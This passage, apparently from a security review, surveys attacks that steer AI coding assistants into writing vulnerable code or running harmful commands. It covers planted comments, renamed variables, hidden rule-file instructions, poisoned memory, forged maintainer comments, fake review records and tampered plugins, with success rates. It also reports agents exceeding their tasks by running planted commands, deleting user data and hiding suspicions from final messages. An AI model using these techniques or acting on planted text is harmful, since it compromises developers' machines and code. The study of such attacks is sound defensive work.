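| Web page | Almost anyone with a forum account | As long as the page stays up and searches find it | The page, if the developer looks it up |
| Instruction file | Anyone whose change the project accepts, and authors of project templates | Every session until someone edits the file, and often in copies of the project | The file, apart from any invisible characters |
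| Stored memory | The user, someone who has taken over the account, and perhaps the author of text the user pastes into a chat | Across separate conversations until the user deletes the entry | An entry in the settings, but seldom any mention in the answer |
| Shared code with no instruction in it | Contributors with the right to change the code | As long as the alteration stays in the code | An edit that looks like ordinary tidying |

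The text that is easiest for an attacker to plant is often the least likely to reach the model. Anyone can post on a forum, but the post has no effect unless an assistant retrieves it. The model reads an instruction file in every session, but someone on the project has to accept the file first.

### Text that looks harmless to people

Coding assistants often search the web when a model doesn't know the answer. In *Inducing Vulnerable Code Generation in LLM Coding Assistants*, Zeng, Go and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4 could solve only 19 of 50 recently answered questions on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. In their attack, HACKODE, the attacker finds an unanswered question and posts a correct answer, with a short string of odd characters in one of the code comments. The code works and is safe for a person to copy, but a model that uses the page as a reference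 produces nearly the same program with one small error, such as writing one item past the end of a block of memory.

The attacker doesn't know how a developer will word the question or what instructions the assistant will add. The string therefore has to work in many different prompts. Let R be the posted answer, s the string, v the vulnerable code, and x₁, x₂ and so on different versions of the rest of the prompt. The attacker searches for the s that gives the lowest value of

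Σᵢ −log π(v | xᵢ, R with s inserted),

which makes the vulnerable code more probable across all the versions together. The search uses the model's parameters to work out which characters to change, so the attacker needs an open-weight model that is the same as the victim's or closely related to it.

Zeng and colleagues tried this on 35 programming problems with four open-weight models of 7 to 15 billion parameters, and 84 percent of the attacks succeeded. When they tested each successful string on five new prompts, only 38 percent of the strings worked on all five, and 57 percent worked on more than half. About half still worked on versions of the models compressed to use less memory. Zeng and colleagues also report a 76 percent success rate on a real application.

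The odd characters have some meaning because the search starts from a string that contains the difference between the safe code and the vulnerable code. A careful reader might notice the strange comment and a clue to its purpose.

In the attack described in *XOXO* (Štorek, Gupta and colleagues, 2025), someone with permission to change a shared project renames variables or functions, without adding a strange comment or changing what the program does. Štorek and colleagues demonstrated it on GitHub Copilot by shortening the name of one variable in a web project. Before the change, Copilot wrote a safe database search for the next feature. Afterwards, it consistently wrote one that was open to SQL injection, across sessions. The researchers reported this to GitHub and believe the company has fixed that particular case.

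A name can have this effect because the model predicts code from all the text before it, including names that don't change what the code does. To find effective names, Štorek and colleagues tried many replacements and combined those that most reduced the model's confidence, measured as the average log-probability of the tokens in its answer. Less confident answers are more often wrong. This search doesn't need the model's parameters, but it took an average of 4,144 queries per attack on GPT-4.1. The researchers couldn't see Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2's token probabilities, so they tried replacements without that guidance, which took an average of 4,690 queries per attack.

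Across eight models, the attack produced working but vulnerable code in 52 percent of cases on average. The rate was 50 percent for GPT-4.1 (6 of 12 tasks) and 40 percent for Claude (4 of 10). These counts are small because the Python test set has only 25 tasks, and an attack counted only where the model had first written correct and secure code. In the cases that Štorek and colleagues examined closely, the vulnerable code usually looked reasonable but lacked a check, as on the portal's upload page.

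Trying names without guidance worked nearly as well as the guided search on most of the open-weight models. This suggests that the models' answers are generally unstable, and that the attacker keeps making harmless changes until one happens to produce a flaw. To use the result, the attacker has to copy the victim's setup closely and guess what the victim will ask for. A developer would have trouble tracing the cause, because none of the seven assistants that Štorek and colleagues surveyed let users view, limit or log the project text it collected.

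### Text that the assistant keeps

An attacker who uses an instruction file doesn't have to guess what the developer will ask for, because the assistant loads the file whatever the request. The Rules File Backdoor, which Pillar Security demonstrated on Cursor and GitHub Copilot, relies on this. According to The Hacker News, the attacker can hide the instruction in invisible characters, such as those that control text direction. A developer who opens the file sees ordinary coding advice, but the model also receives the hidden instruction.

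Cursor and GitHub replied that users are responsible for reviewing suggestions. That is partly reasonable, because users have to review code anyway and someone who can change a project's files could also do other damage. But correcting the code leaves the rule file in place. The companies could also warn users about invisible characters without judging whether the advice is good, though a warning wouldn't catch bad advice written in visible text.

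Some chat assistants also keep notes about a user from one conversation to the next. In *Insecure Coding Preferences in Long-Term Memory*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when one of those notes records an insecure coding preference. In their threat model, a developer tells the assistant to remember an insecure shortcut that makes debugging easier, then forgets about it. No attacker is involved. The researchers wrote a matching preference for each of 194 tasks in five programming languages, then asked for the code three times each with and without the memory. They tested ChatGPT (with GPT-4o) and Gemini 2.5 Flash in the summer of 2025, and Qwen-3.5-Plus and Grok-4.2 in the spring of 2026.

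The average rate of vulnerable code rose for every assistant in every language, by 2.7 to 50.3 percentage points. Qwen had both the smallest increase, from 61.4 to 64.1 percent in Python, and the largest, from about 49 to 99 percent in Go. Newer models were not consistently safer, and a model's result in one language is weak evidence of how it will do in another.

Chen and colleagues also gave two of the assistants the same preferences directly in the user's prompt.

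| Assistant and source of the preference | Vulnerable answers | Vulnerable answers with a security warning | Answers that mention the preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, no preference | 53.0% | 22.0% | 0% |
| ChatGPT, stored memory | 64.0% | 27.6% | 2.3% |
| ChatGPT, user's prompt | 61.3% | 67.4% | 56.3% |
| Gemini, no preference | 55.0% | 13.9% | 0% |
| Gemini, stored memory | 70.3% | 15.2% | 10.3% |
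| Gemini, user's prompt | 62.0% | 57.5% | 57.3% |

Vulnerable code was only slightly more common in ChatGPT, and somewhat more common in Gemini, when the preference was stored in memory than when the developer typed it into the prompt. The difference in warnings was larger. Both assistants usually warned about the flaws when the preference was in the prompt, where the developer already knew about it, but seldom when it came from memory, where the developer might have forgotten it.

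The insecure preferences were also unlikely to be removed by accident. When the user stated a different preference, both ChatGPT and Gemini kept the old one alongside it. When the new preference directly contradicted the old one, ChatGPT replaced the old one. Gemini stored both, but its code became about as secure as it had been without the memory. Adding up to 14 harmless preferences did not weaken the effect of the insecure one in ChatGPT.

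Chen and colleagues had a language model screen each preference before the assistant stored it, and the screen caught all 29 risky entries for ChatGPT and all 28 for Gemini. But every entry in that test was risky, so the result doesn't show how many harmless preferences the screen would block. A general reminder to write secure code reduced the flaws but did not eliminate them. In ChatGPT, it also made the code fail its ordinary tests more often.

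An attacker could use stored memory in at least two ways. Someone who has stolen the account could add a preference, much as the thief in Ryu and colleagues' study edited ChatGPT's Custom Instructions. An outsider could put a sentence containing "please remember that" in sample code. Chen and colleagues note that ChatGPT can store such a sentence from a comment in text the user provides, but they did not measure how often an outsider could make this happen.

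### An insecure instruction in a comment

Two experiments from October 2026 tested plainly worded instructions, and their results seem to conflict. In the first, Munir and colleagues had ten open-weight models, with 3 to 13 billion parameters, complete 700 unfinished programs built with Flask, a Python web framework. Each program contained a comment describing an insecure way to finish it. Depending on the model, 77.4 to 92.3 percent of the completions contained a weakness of medium severity or worse, compared with 1.7 to 5.1 percent on 700 ordinary Python tasks without an insecure comment.

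The models with further training to follow instructions averaged 84.5 percent, compared with 86.5 percent for those without it, and the larger models did no better than the smaller ones. In a separate check with 30 programs and two models, moving the comment to the top or bottom of the file made little difference. The models don't seem to need training in following instructions to act on a comment, probably because comments in ordinary code often describe what comes next.

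However, the prompt told the model to complete every part of the program marked by such a comment, so the comment was the task itself. One published example requires a function that runs an operating-system command named in the visitor's web request, which is dangerous however carefully the model writes it. In the portal example, by contrast, the developer asks for an upload page, and the attacker's comment is in a different file that the agent opens. A model that fails Munir and colleagues' test every time could therefore still ignore the attacker's comment.

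### General advice in an instruction file

Santos de Moura, Güler and Noller of Ruhr University Bochum ran the second experiment, reported in *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files* (2026). They planted an instruction file in real C and C++ projects and then gave coding agents ordinary tasks. The 36 tasks came from SecRepoBench, the benchmark in which an agent fills in missing code where developers once fixed a vulnerability.

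The files presented removing protective checks as good engineering. Their argument was that code inside a project should trust the data it receives, because the part of the program that first accepts the data is responsible for checking it. The files didn't mention security or the function the agent had to write. For each of 12 types of weakness, the researchers prepared a moderate version of about 400 words and a forceful version of 600 to 700 words.

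The coding agents tested were Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 5.5, and OpenCode, running two open-weight models, Qwen 3.8 27B and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Each agent did each task once without a file and once with each version of the file. The measure of security was the benchmark's own test, which checks for a known crash.

The share of secure completions changed by between −8 and +6 percentage points, and four of the six changes were improvements. Santos de Moura and colleagues compared 204 pairs of completions, each pair written by one agent for one task, once with a file and once without. In 30 pairs, only one completion was secure, and in half of those it was the one written with the file.

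The agents gained as many secure completions as they lost. If the files had reduced the share of secure code by 10 points on average, the agents would have had a net loss of about 20, so an average effect that large looks unlikely for files of this kind. The test could easily have missed a smaller average effect, or a larger one in a single agent. With 36 tasks per agent, a change of fewer than six tasks, or about 17 points, could be due to chance.

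### Why the two results differ

| | Munir and colleagues | Santos de Moura and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Planted text | A comment describing one insecure task | General advice against protective checks |
| User's request | Complete the parts marked by the comment | Fill a gap in the project, with no mention of the file |
| Models | Ten open-weight models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, without tools | Three newer models working as agents in a project |
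| Comparison | Different tasks, mostly with little room for a security flaw | The same tasks without the file |
| Test for flaws | Five automated detectors | An input known to crash the vulnerable program |
| Answers | 700 per model and condition | 36 per agent and condition (30 for Qwen) |

The wording of the planted text probably explains much of the difference. A comment that describes the insecure code leaves much less to interpretation than general advice, because an agent that reads general advice has to decide whether it applies to the line it is writing. The advice is also partly sound, since many programs check data once, when it enters. The flaw appears only if the agent trusts data that has not been checked elsewhere.

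The memory study supports this explanation. Chen and colleagues used the same tasks with and without a preference and ran security tests on the code, as the Bochum researchers did, but each preference named a particular insecure technique. The vulnerability rate rose in every comparison. The studies also differed in their models, languages and tools, so this doesn't prove that the specific wording made the difference.

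The choice of comparison also makes Munir and colleagues' effect look larger than it is. Every program with an insecure comment passed a visitor's input to a sensitive operation, but the ordinary tasks seldom did. Nobody has measured how often the ten models would write vulnerable code for the Flask programs if the comments were harmless. If the rate were 40 percent, about what Pearce and colleagues found for Copilot, the insecure comments would have added roughly 37 to 52 percentage points, instead of the 74 to 88 implied by the published comparison. That would still be a large effect.

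Munir and colleagues did not test the same programs with secure comments, partly because the detectors might flag the surrounding code either way. Some of the attack rate may therefore come from unfinished programs that the detectors would have flagged even with a secure comment.

When Munir and colleagues left out the detector that matched known insecure patterns, the attack rates fell to between about 46 and 79 percent, still far above the rates for ordinary tasks. The Bochum test can miss flaws because it tries only one crashing input per task. An agent could follow the bad advice, leave out a different check and still pass. The test also counts code that doesn't compile as insecure, although such code would never reach a user.

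It is harder to tell how much the stronger models and the agent setup contributed. An agent reads a lot of project code besides the instruction file, so the file is a smaller part of what influences it. Newer models may also be better at recognising bad advice. But in one example from Munir and colleagues, a much larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, refused a direct request for insecure code and then wrote it when the same request appeared as a comment in an unfinished program. One example can't show how often this happens, but it suggests that a model's refusals in conversation are a poor guide to how it completes code.

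Running each task only once helps explain why the Bochum results show no clear direction, but it can't account for the whole gap. An effect of 70 or 80 points would still have been obvious.

Munir and colleagues therefore haven't shown that an outsider's comment can take over an unrelated request in a real coding assistant. Santos de Moura and colleagues haven't shown that instruction files are safe, because a file that named a specific insecure technique might have had a larger effect. They plan to run each task at least three times and test more agents. They also plan to add a harmless file as a control, because any long instruction file might change an agent's code a little, whatever advice it contains.

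### What the agents told the developer

Claude Code named the instruction file in about two thirds of its final messages, which developers normally read. In one case it explained that it had added no extra checks because the instruction file called for none, and warned that malformed input could still cause a fault. The code was insecure, whereas the version written without the file was secure. A developer who read that message would have known about both the weakness and its likely cause.

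OpenCode rarely named the file in its final messages with either model. The models' written reasoning mentioned it much more often, and in 18 sessions called it an attack. Only four of those sessions' final messages named the file, so a developer would usually have had to read the reasoning to learn that the model suspected anything. Claude Code never called the file an attack, but it records only a summary of its reasoning, so the comparison with OpenCode is uneven.

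Recognising the attack did not reliably protect the code. In one session, DeepSeek wrote in its reasoning that the forceful file was an attempt to make it write unsafe code and that it would disregard the file. Its code was still insecure, while the code from the session without the file was secure. Across the 18 sessions, three completions were insecure where the version without the file had been secure, and for two the reverse was true.

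These numbers are too small to show that the file influenced the agents after they had rejected it. An agent that ignores bad advice can still make the same mistake by itself. Either way, a note that the agent spotted and ignored a suspicious file gives the developer little evidence that the code is secure.

The forceful files attracted more suspicion than the moderate ones. DeepSeek flagged the forceful version as an attack in a third of its sessions and the moderate version in none. The forceful wording also didn't consistently produce less secure code, so an attacker who wants to avoid notice has a reason to use moderate wording.

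### What is known about the strongest closed models

None of these five studies of text-based steering tested Anthropic's Opus models or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The strongest closed model they tested was probably Claude Sonnet 5.5, which was given general advice and one attempt per task. Štorek and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2, which several generations of models have since replaced. Chen and colleagues included Grok-4.2, whose rate of vulnerable JavaScript code rose from about 51 to 91 percent with the insecure preferences. That is a large effect in a commercial model from 2026, but the instruction was specific and came through the user's own memory.

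The best evidence that surrounding text can weaken the code of stronger models is still a result from Sun and colleagues, whose test involved no attacker. They measured a 49-point gap for GPT-5.6 Sol between secure and insecure neighbouring code. That gap is far larger than any change in the Bochum experiment, which also used C and C++ projects, but the two teams chose their tasks differently, so the sizes aren't strictly comparable. Still, an attacker who can change a shared project might achieve more by adding a few insecure functions for the agent to imitate than by adding a page of bad advice, though reviewers and scanners could find the functions.

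## When a coding agent acts on its own execution environment

The comments and instruction files that can steer a model towards insecure code can also lead a coding agent to run harmful commands.

### From a comment to a running command

In the portal example, the agent reads the attacker's comment, treats it as part of the job and requests a command. The request is only text in a format that the harness recognises, so it has not yet affected the machine. The harness checks the request against its permission rules, then runs the command, refuses it or prompts the developer to decide.

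If the command runs, the model can use its output to adjust the next one. In *Your AI, My Shell*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) planted an instruction to look for cloud credentials. The coding tool Cursor searched the whole disk, then narrowed the search to the home folder, and finally listed the folder where developers usually keep such credentials. Someone who writes an ordinary malicious script has to guess how the victim's machine is organised, but a steered agent can find out as it goes.

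An attacker can also get an agent to run harmful code without steering the model. Software projects contain code that runs whenever someone builds or tests the program. If an attacker has altered that code, an agent that runs the tests also runs the attacker's addition. The same would happen to a developer running the tests, so this weakness is older than coding agents.

### What the command can reach

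The damage depends first on which credentials the command can read. According to Help Net Security's *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools* (2026), a program running with a developer's permissions on their machine can read the keys that log the developer into other computers, cloud credentials, the history of typed commands and the source code of other projects. A build server may instead hold deployment keys and signing certificates, which an attacker could use to send altered software to customers.

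At the Black Hat conference in August 2026, Novee Security researcher Elad Meged demonstrated attacks on build systems. *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* (Witts, 2026) reports that he stole secrets from repositories belonging to Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which were running their own agents with default settings. These companies presumably understand the risks better than most of their customers.

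eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026* reports that all three have since released mitigations. Google gave the flaw in its Gemini CLI agent the maximum severity score of 10 and changed what the agent trusts when no user is present to answer a prompt. In Codex, an attacker could get instructions written into AGENTS.md, where later sessions would read them. OpenAI now documents that file as untrusted input.

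A command needs a network connection to send a stolen key to the attacker or download more malicious code. Without one, it can still delete files or change the project. An attacker can also waste the victim's money. In *CARI* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), attackers trapped agents in repeated rounds of debugging that used more than 2,000 times as many tokens as the normal task.

The last condition is whether anyone has to approve the command. Some developers let the agent run every command without approval, which Liu and colleagues describe as common. A stricter setting lets the product run commands it classifies as safe and ask about the rest. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn* describes how Heidy Khlaaf and Boyan Milanov of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, bypassed that check in July 2026.

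In one demonstration, researchers hid instructions in an open-source library and asked Claude Code and Codex to check the library for security problems. The library's documentation presented a script as a normal part of the check. The agents ran it without asking, and it started a hidden malicious program. The attack worked with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, among other models. The demonstration doesn't show how often such attacks would succeed, but it shows that they can reach even developers who ask for a security check, who are more careful than most.

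Even when a tool asks for approval, the prompt may not protect the developer. The security company Adversa AI examined Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Cursor CLI and GitHub's Copilot CLI. When a developer opens a project, each tool asks whether to trust it, with "yes" as the default answer. If the developer presses Enter, the tool starts any helper programs listed in the project's files, before the model has done anything. An earlier version of Claude Code's prompt warned about this and offered to leave the helpers off, but Anthropic removed that option. On a build server, Claude Code starts the helpers without showing the prompt.

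Broad permissions are dangerous even without an attacker. Liu and colleagues cite complaints on Cursor's forum that the agent tried to wipe a user's computer during normal work. The user noticed only after the agent had deleted important data.

### How often agents ran a planted command

Liu and colleagues wrote 314 instructions for harmful or suspicious actions, covering 70 techniques in MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue of real attackers' methods. They put the instructions in rule files and asked the agent to reorganise the project's code. They turned on automatic approval for all commands and ran each test once.

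In Cursor's automatic mode, which selects the model for the user, attacks succeeded 66.9 to 84.1 percent of the time across five projects. The researchers also compared products and models on one of those projects.

| Product and model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Cursor, automatic choice of model | 83.4% |
| Cursor with Claude 4 Sonnet | 69.1% |
| GitHub Copilot with Claude 4 Sonnet | 52.2% |
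| GitHub Copilot with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41.1% |

Claude 4 Sonnet followed the planted instructions about 17 percentage points less often in Copilot than in Cursor, so the product's own instructions and controls seem to matter as well as the model.

Liu and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the agent ran a relevant part of the command, even if the command achieved nothing. In a sample they checked by hand, 89.6 percent of these attacks had fully carried out the intended action. Applying that share to the highest success rate gives about 75 percent.

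Some of the actions were also much less serious than others. The success rate averaged 91 percent for discovery, which includes harmless-looking commands such as listing the machine's settings, and was 56 percent (25 of 45 attempts) for sending data out.

In a smaller test with 20 planted instructions, between 15 and 19 worked, whatever the developer asked for. The attacker's wording mattered much more, and almost none of the attacks worked with two of the five wordings. The headline rates therefore apply when the attacker has found effective wording and the developer has switched off approval. The models date from 2025, so the same text might work less often today.

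### Why running tests is riskier than fixing a bug

Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Payload*, studied the attacks that don't require steering the agent. They added malicious code to the test files or build settings of 20 real projects and asked agents to do ordinary tasks. The code tried to send a secret to the researchers' server, and an attack counted as successful only if the secret arrived. The agents could run any command without approval.

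| Task | Codex with GPT-5.4 | Codex with GPT-5.5 | OpenCode with GPT-5.4 | Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set up the project | 29.6% | 23.8% | 12.2% | 7.6% |
| Run the tests | 44.7% | 41.9% | 13.1% | 12.2% |
| Fix a bug | 4.4% | 10.6% | 0.6% | 4.6% |
| Add a requested feature | 11.9% | 15.6% | 5.0% | 1.9% |

Each figure comes from roughly 150 runs, so small differences, such as the one between 0.6 and 4.6 percent, may be due to chance. The increase for running tests in Codex is far too large to be explained by chance.

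When an agent fixes a bug, it often runs only the tests it needs, so it may never reach the malicious code. When it has to run all the tests, it seems to treat the test files as code to run rather than inspect. In one project, Codex noticed a suspicious command in the build settings during setup and warned the user. When asked to run the same project's tests, it read an altered test file and ran it without comment. Across all the projects, Codex with GPT-5.4 raised an alert in 30.9 percent of setup runs and 8.2 percent of test runs.

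Some attacks succeeded even though the agent never read the altered file. Zhu and colleagues' percentages imply that Codex with GPT-5.4 did not open the file in 44 of 159 test runs, and that the secret still leaked in 12 of those. Even a model that recognised every suspicious line would not have prevented these 12 leaks, because the line never entered its prompt.

Adding security rules to Codex's instructions raised the share of runs in which it warned users from 10.5 to 14.8 percent. But the attack success rate hardly changed, going from 22.6 to 22.3 percent. Zhu and colleagues explain that the warning often came after the malicious code had run.

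GPT-5.4 was much safer in OpenCode than in Codex, which again suggests that the product matters. But OpenCode also completed fewer of its tasks (21 percent, compared with 37 percent for Codex), and an agent that does less work has fewer chances to run the malicious code. The completion figures also look unreliable, because Zhu and colleagues give 64 percent elsewhere for the same Codex runs and record no completed tasks in 610 runs of Claude Code. The results are therefore good evidence that the task matters but much weaker evidence that one product is safer than another.

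A developer who ran all the tests by hand would presumably have run the malicious code almost every time. Codex sometimes avoided it, so the agent was not necessarily more dangerous than a person doing the same job. The added risk comes from how many unfamiliar projects a developer may now hand to an agent without looking at them first.

### Instructions that look like error messages

The same text can be much more effective when it appears at the moment the agent needs help. Fu and colleagues tested this by placing identical malicious instructions in a file of debugging information, a log of what the program had done, and an error message that the agent received after taking an action.

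| Where the instruction appeared | GPT-5.4-mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Debugging file | 8.9% | 2.2% |
| Program log | 35.6% | 57.8% |
| Error message | 93.3% | 97.8% |

An agent has to act on error messages to do its job. If a test fails because a file is missing, the right response is usually to create the file. An attacker can exploit this by writing a message that describes a harmful action as the fix.

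These figures come from a simple research agent. The attacks worked less often in commercial products, succeeding 61.3 percent of the time with Codex and 58.7 percent with Claude Code. The products blocked several instructions that openly asked for something dangerous, but were less reliable at blocking actions that looked like routine maintenance.

Liu and colleagues' rule files succeeded, while the rates for the debugging file were low, even though both kinds of file were ordinary files in the project. The model probably gives more weight to text in a rule file because rule files are supposed to contain instructions, whereas debugging files are supposed to contain information.

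An attacker needs more access to use error messages than to post a comment. Fu and colleagues assume the attacker controls a working part of the project, such as a server the victim's agent has to contact. A dishonest coworker or someone who has broken into that server could have this control, but most strangers could not.

### Forging the author of a comment

*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) shows that an attacker could make a comment appear to come from a project's maintainer, the person responsible for its code. Telling an agent to follow advice only from the maintainer therefore failed to stop the attack.

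When an agent retrieves a discussion from GitHub, the tool returns each comment with its author's name. The name is trustworthy because GitHub supplies it, but anyone can write the comment text. The attacker writes a comment containing text that looks like a second comment, labeled with the maintainer's name. An ordinary program would still treat all of it as one comment by the attacker, but the model may treat it as two because it infers where each comment begins and ends from how the text looks.

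Choi and colleagues write the model's input as (I, D_T, D_U), where I is the instructions, D_T is trusted data such as authors' names, and D_U is untrusted data such as the comments themselves. The attacker adds text A to the untrusted data. In an ordinary prompt injection, the model behaves as if A were part of the instructions:

LLM(I, D_T, D_U + A) ≈ LLM(I + A, D_T, D_U).

In the forged-comment attack, it behaves as if A were part of the trusted data:

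LLM(I, D_T, D_U + A) ≈ LLM(I, D_T + A, D_U).

The agent is still following the developer's request to apply the maintainer's fix, and is wrong only about who wrote the fix. Choi and colleagues confirmed that this mistake could make Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI run an attacker's command. They reported the problem to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which all acknowledged it.

All three products ask for approval by default before running such a command. But the agent would tell the developer that the maintainer had recommended the command, and Choi and colleagues think most people would then approve it. They didn't test this with real developers. Someone who opened the discussion on GitHub would see the true author, though few people are likely to check every command that way.

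The researchers did not measure how often the attack works against the coding products, but they ran a related test with GPT-5.2 on simulated office tasks such as handling email and bank payments. Ordinary prompt injections succeeded in 0.2 percent of 935 attempts, while forged data succeeded in 49.1 percent of 108 attempts. A model that refuses nearly all of an outsider's instructions can therefore still accept false information from an outsider.

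### Attacks that don't involve the model's judgment

Meged's and Choi's attacks exploited what agents trust. Two cases from the autumn of 2026 also affected users of coding agents, but those users would have been no safer with a model that resisted every malicious instruction.

The first was Plugin4Shell, a flaw in how agents install plugins, add-ons that give an agent new tools or instructions. A marketplace can "pin" a plugin to the exact version reviewed by specifying that version's identifier. Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (2026) reports that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI requested the pinned version but did not check that they had received it. An attacker who controlled the plugin's repository could therefore substitute different code.

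Claude Code and Codex update plugins automatically by default, so a substitution could reach someone who had installed a reviewed plugin months earlier and done nothing since. The attacker could publish a useful plugin and wait for people to adopt it, or take over one that already had users. AIR, the security company that found the flaw, says an earlier plugin of its own spread to more than 26,000 agents before its removal.

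AIR found the flaw in May 2026 and told the companies in June. Anthropic and OpenAI have fixed it. Microsoft had not released a fix for Copilot when AIR published its findings in September, and Google is retiring Gemini CLI instead of repairing it. According to IlSoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI*, GitHub replied that its platform doesn't allow the misleading version names that the attack on Copilot needs. AIR objected that Copilot can also install plugins from other sites.

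AIR overstates the risk when it claims that anyone who installs marketplace plugins is exposed, because GitHub's rule protects plugins hosted on GitHub, though not those hosted elsewhere. AIR built working attacks against all four products, which is good evidence that the flaw was real, but not that criminals used it.

The second case was an actual attack, in which Cursor's marketplace offered a tampered version of Anthropic's Claude Code extension for about 11 hours on 29 October 2026. Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* reports that at most 5,000 users were affected. The malicious code ran as soon as the editor loaded the extension, before Claude Code started. It tried to give the attacker a way to log in to the machine, and it kept running after the user closed the editor.

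The code also sent the attacker the names of up to 40 settings that appeared to hold passwords or keys, but left the values on the machine. Phorion, the security company that analysed it, thinks the attacker wanted a list of the most valuable machines to return to later. The harm from direct execution is therefore not always immediate. Cursor says the attacker could not have logged in to most Macs and Windows machines, because the extension lacked the necessary permissions. The company also got the attacker's server taken offline.

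Phorion said it had found the tampered version on Open VSX, a public marketplace that several code editors use. Ax Sharma of Manifold Security disputes that the Open VSX copy was compromised and says the problem was in Cursor's own marketplace. Cursor has confirmed only that the copy in its marketplace was compromised.

A count of attacks on coding agents that combined these three cases would be a poor guide to how often attackers steer models. Better training might have helped a model resist Meged's instructions, but Plugin4Shell needed a fix to the software that installs plugins, and the tampered extension called for better security at the marketplace.

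### When an agent puts the attacker's code into a project

Liu and colleagues also tested what happens if an agent cannot run terminal commands freely. They changed the planted instructions so that the agent would write the harmful command into the project's source code. In 277 of 314 tests (88.2 percent), the code contained at least part of what they had asked for. A developer who later ran the program would run the command too, without seeing an approval prompt from the agent.

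The result is malicious code, not a planted vulnerability. A reviewer would spot it more easily than a missing file-name check, since an upload page has no reason to search the disk for passwords. But the test shows that limiting the agent's commands may only delay an attack if nobody checks the code before running it.

Choi and colleagues found a more direct way to attack the software supply chain. Many developers ask an agent to review pull requests (proposed changes to a project) and accept those that are safe. The attacker submits a malicious pull request whose description imitates a record of the agent having already examined the code and found it harmless. The researchers confirmed that this could mislead Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI into accepting the change without looking at the real code.

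By default, the products asked the developer to approve the merge, but their explanations again made it look safe. If the project were a popular library, its users could receive the attacker's code in the next release. An attacker could use the same method to submit a subtle vulnerability instead of obviously malicious code, without needing the model to write the flaw. The agent's log would still be a useful clue, because it would show no request to open the changed code.

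## Do reviewers, tests and scanners catch planted vulnerabilities?

The portal's upload page goes through several checks before a customer installs it. The developer reads it, automated tests run it, and a static analysis tool scans it. An AI reviewer, a language model that reads a proposed change and approves or rejects it, may also check it, and someone may test the finished page's security by attacking it. A planted vulnerability reaches customers only if every check misses it or the company skips the ones that would have caught it.

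### Why a missing check is hard to notice

A reviewer can question a malicious line that an agent has added, but to catch a missing file-name check, the reviewer has to know that the page should contain one and notice that nothing in the code does that job. Reviewers also tend to read a diff, which shows the lines that a change adds or removes, and a check that never existed doesn't appear there as a removed line.

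Code can also contain a check that doesn't work. Ryu and colleagues note that one wrong punctuation mark in an input filter can leave a program open to attack, and that some characters look almost identical on screen. Developers have avoided many flaws without understanding every attack by following a few safe habits, such as using a trusted library function. Ryu and colleagues think steered models take away this shortcut. A reviewer of a steered model's code has to recognise whichever flaw the attacker chose, and Ryu and colleagues' attacks could produce 13 types.

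### What developers did with flawed code

Ryu and colleagues tested their two attacks on 21 unpaid volunteers, mostly graduate students with formal security training, between November 2024 and May 2025. Each participant used ChatGPT for two Python tasks. One was the backend of a website that saves visitors' comments in a database and shows the latest five, and the other was a program that encrypts and decrypts text. Neither task description mentioned security.

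Eight participants used ChatGPT with Custom Instructions that the researchers had altered, as an account thief might. The other 13 used a browser with a malicious extension, which was meant to introduce a SQL injection vulnerability in the first program and weak encryption in the second. The extension left ChatGPT's answer on the screen unchanged. But when a participant pressed the copy button, the extension put a flawed version on the clipboard, written by a small model on the researchers' server. Participants who reviewed only the answer on the screen therefore did not review the code they submitted.

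Seven of the eight participants and 10 of the 13 submitted code with both flaws. With samples this small, the true rates could be anywhere from about half to nearly all. The other four didn't recognise the attack either. Ryu and colleagues attribute two of the clean results to shortcomings in the attack. Of the remaining two participants, one had typed the code by hand, and the other thought the clipboard still held an earlier participant's work.

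In a survey after the tasks, 13 of the 21 participants said they rarely or never considered that ChatGPT's code might be malicious. The more often participants considered it, the fewer flaws they tended to submit (a correlation of −0.44, p = 0.04). But nobody avoided a flaw by recognising the attack, so this is poor evidence that awareness helps people detect attacks.

The main results also leave out 22 people who tried an earlier version of the extension. Only two of them submitted both flaws, mostly because the extension worked badly, but Ryu and colleagues classed four as having resisted the attack. One noticed the SQL injection and asked ChatGPT to avoid it. Two others discovered that the copy button gave them different code from what was on the screen. People with this training can apparently catch a clumsy attack, but Ryu and colleagues improved the extension before the later participants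 used it.

Yan and colleagues had run a similar study for CodeBreaker, their poisoning attack. Their 10 participants averaged 5.7 years of programming experience, and six had security experience. The researchers concealed the study's purpose. A poisoned model first helped each participant write a web page listing product categories, and suggested code with two planted flaws. A clean model then helped them write a chat server.

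All 10 participants kept both flaws, although some edited the suggestions slightly. One, dissatisfied with the code, changed more of it than the others did, but was concerned with whether it worked. Yan and colleagues found no significant difference in how readily participants accepted the two models' code. But 10 people are too few to rule out a difference, and participants used each model for a different task.

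An earlier study, *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2024), had similar results. According to Ryu and colleagues, it found that many users of AI coding tools were unaware of such attacks and many accepted insecure code from a poisoned model. Two of its researchers also worked on CodeBreaker, so the two studies are not fully independent.

The EviLLM and CodeBreaker participants worked alone, on small programs that nobody would use. Their results are fairly good evidence that developers overlook flaws while trying to get something working, but weaker evidence about whether a colleague assigned to review the change would miss them.

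### A flaw divided among routine requests

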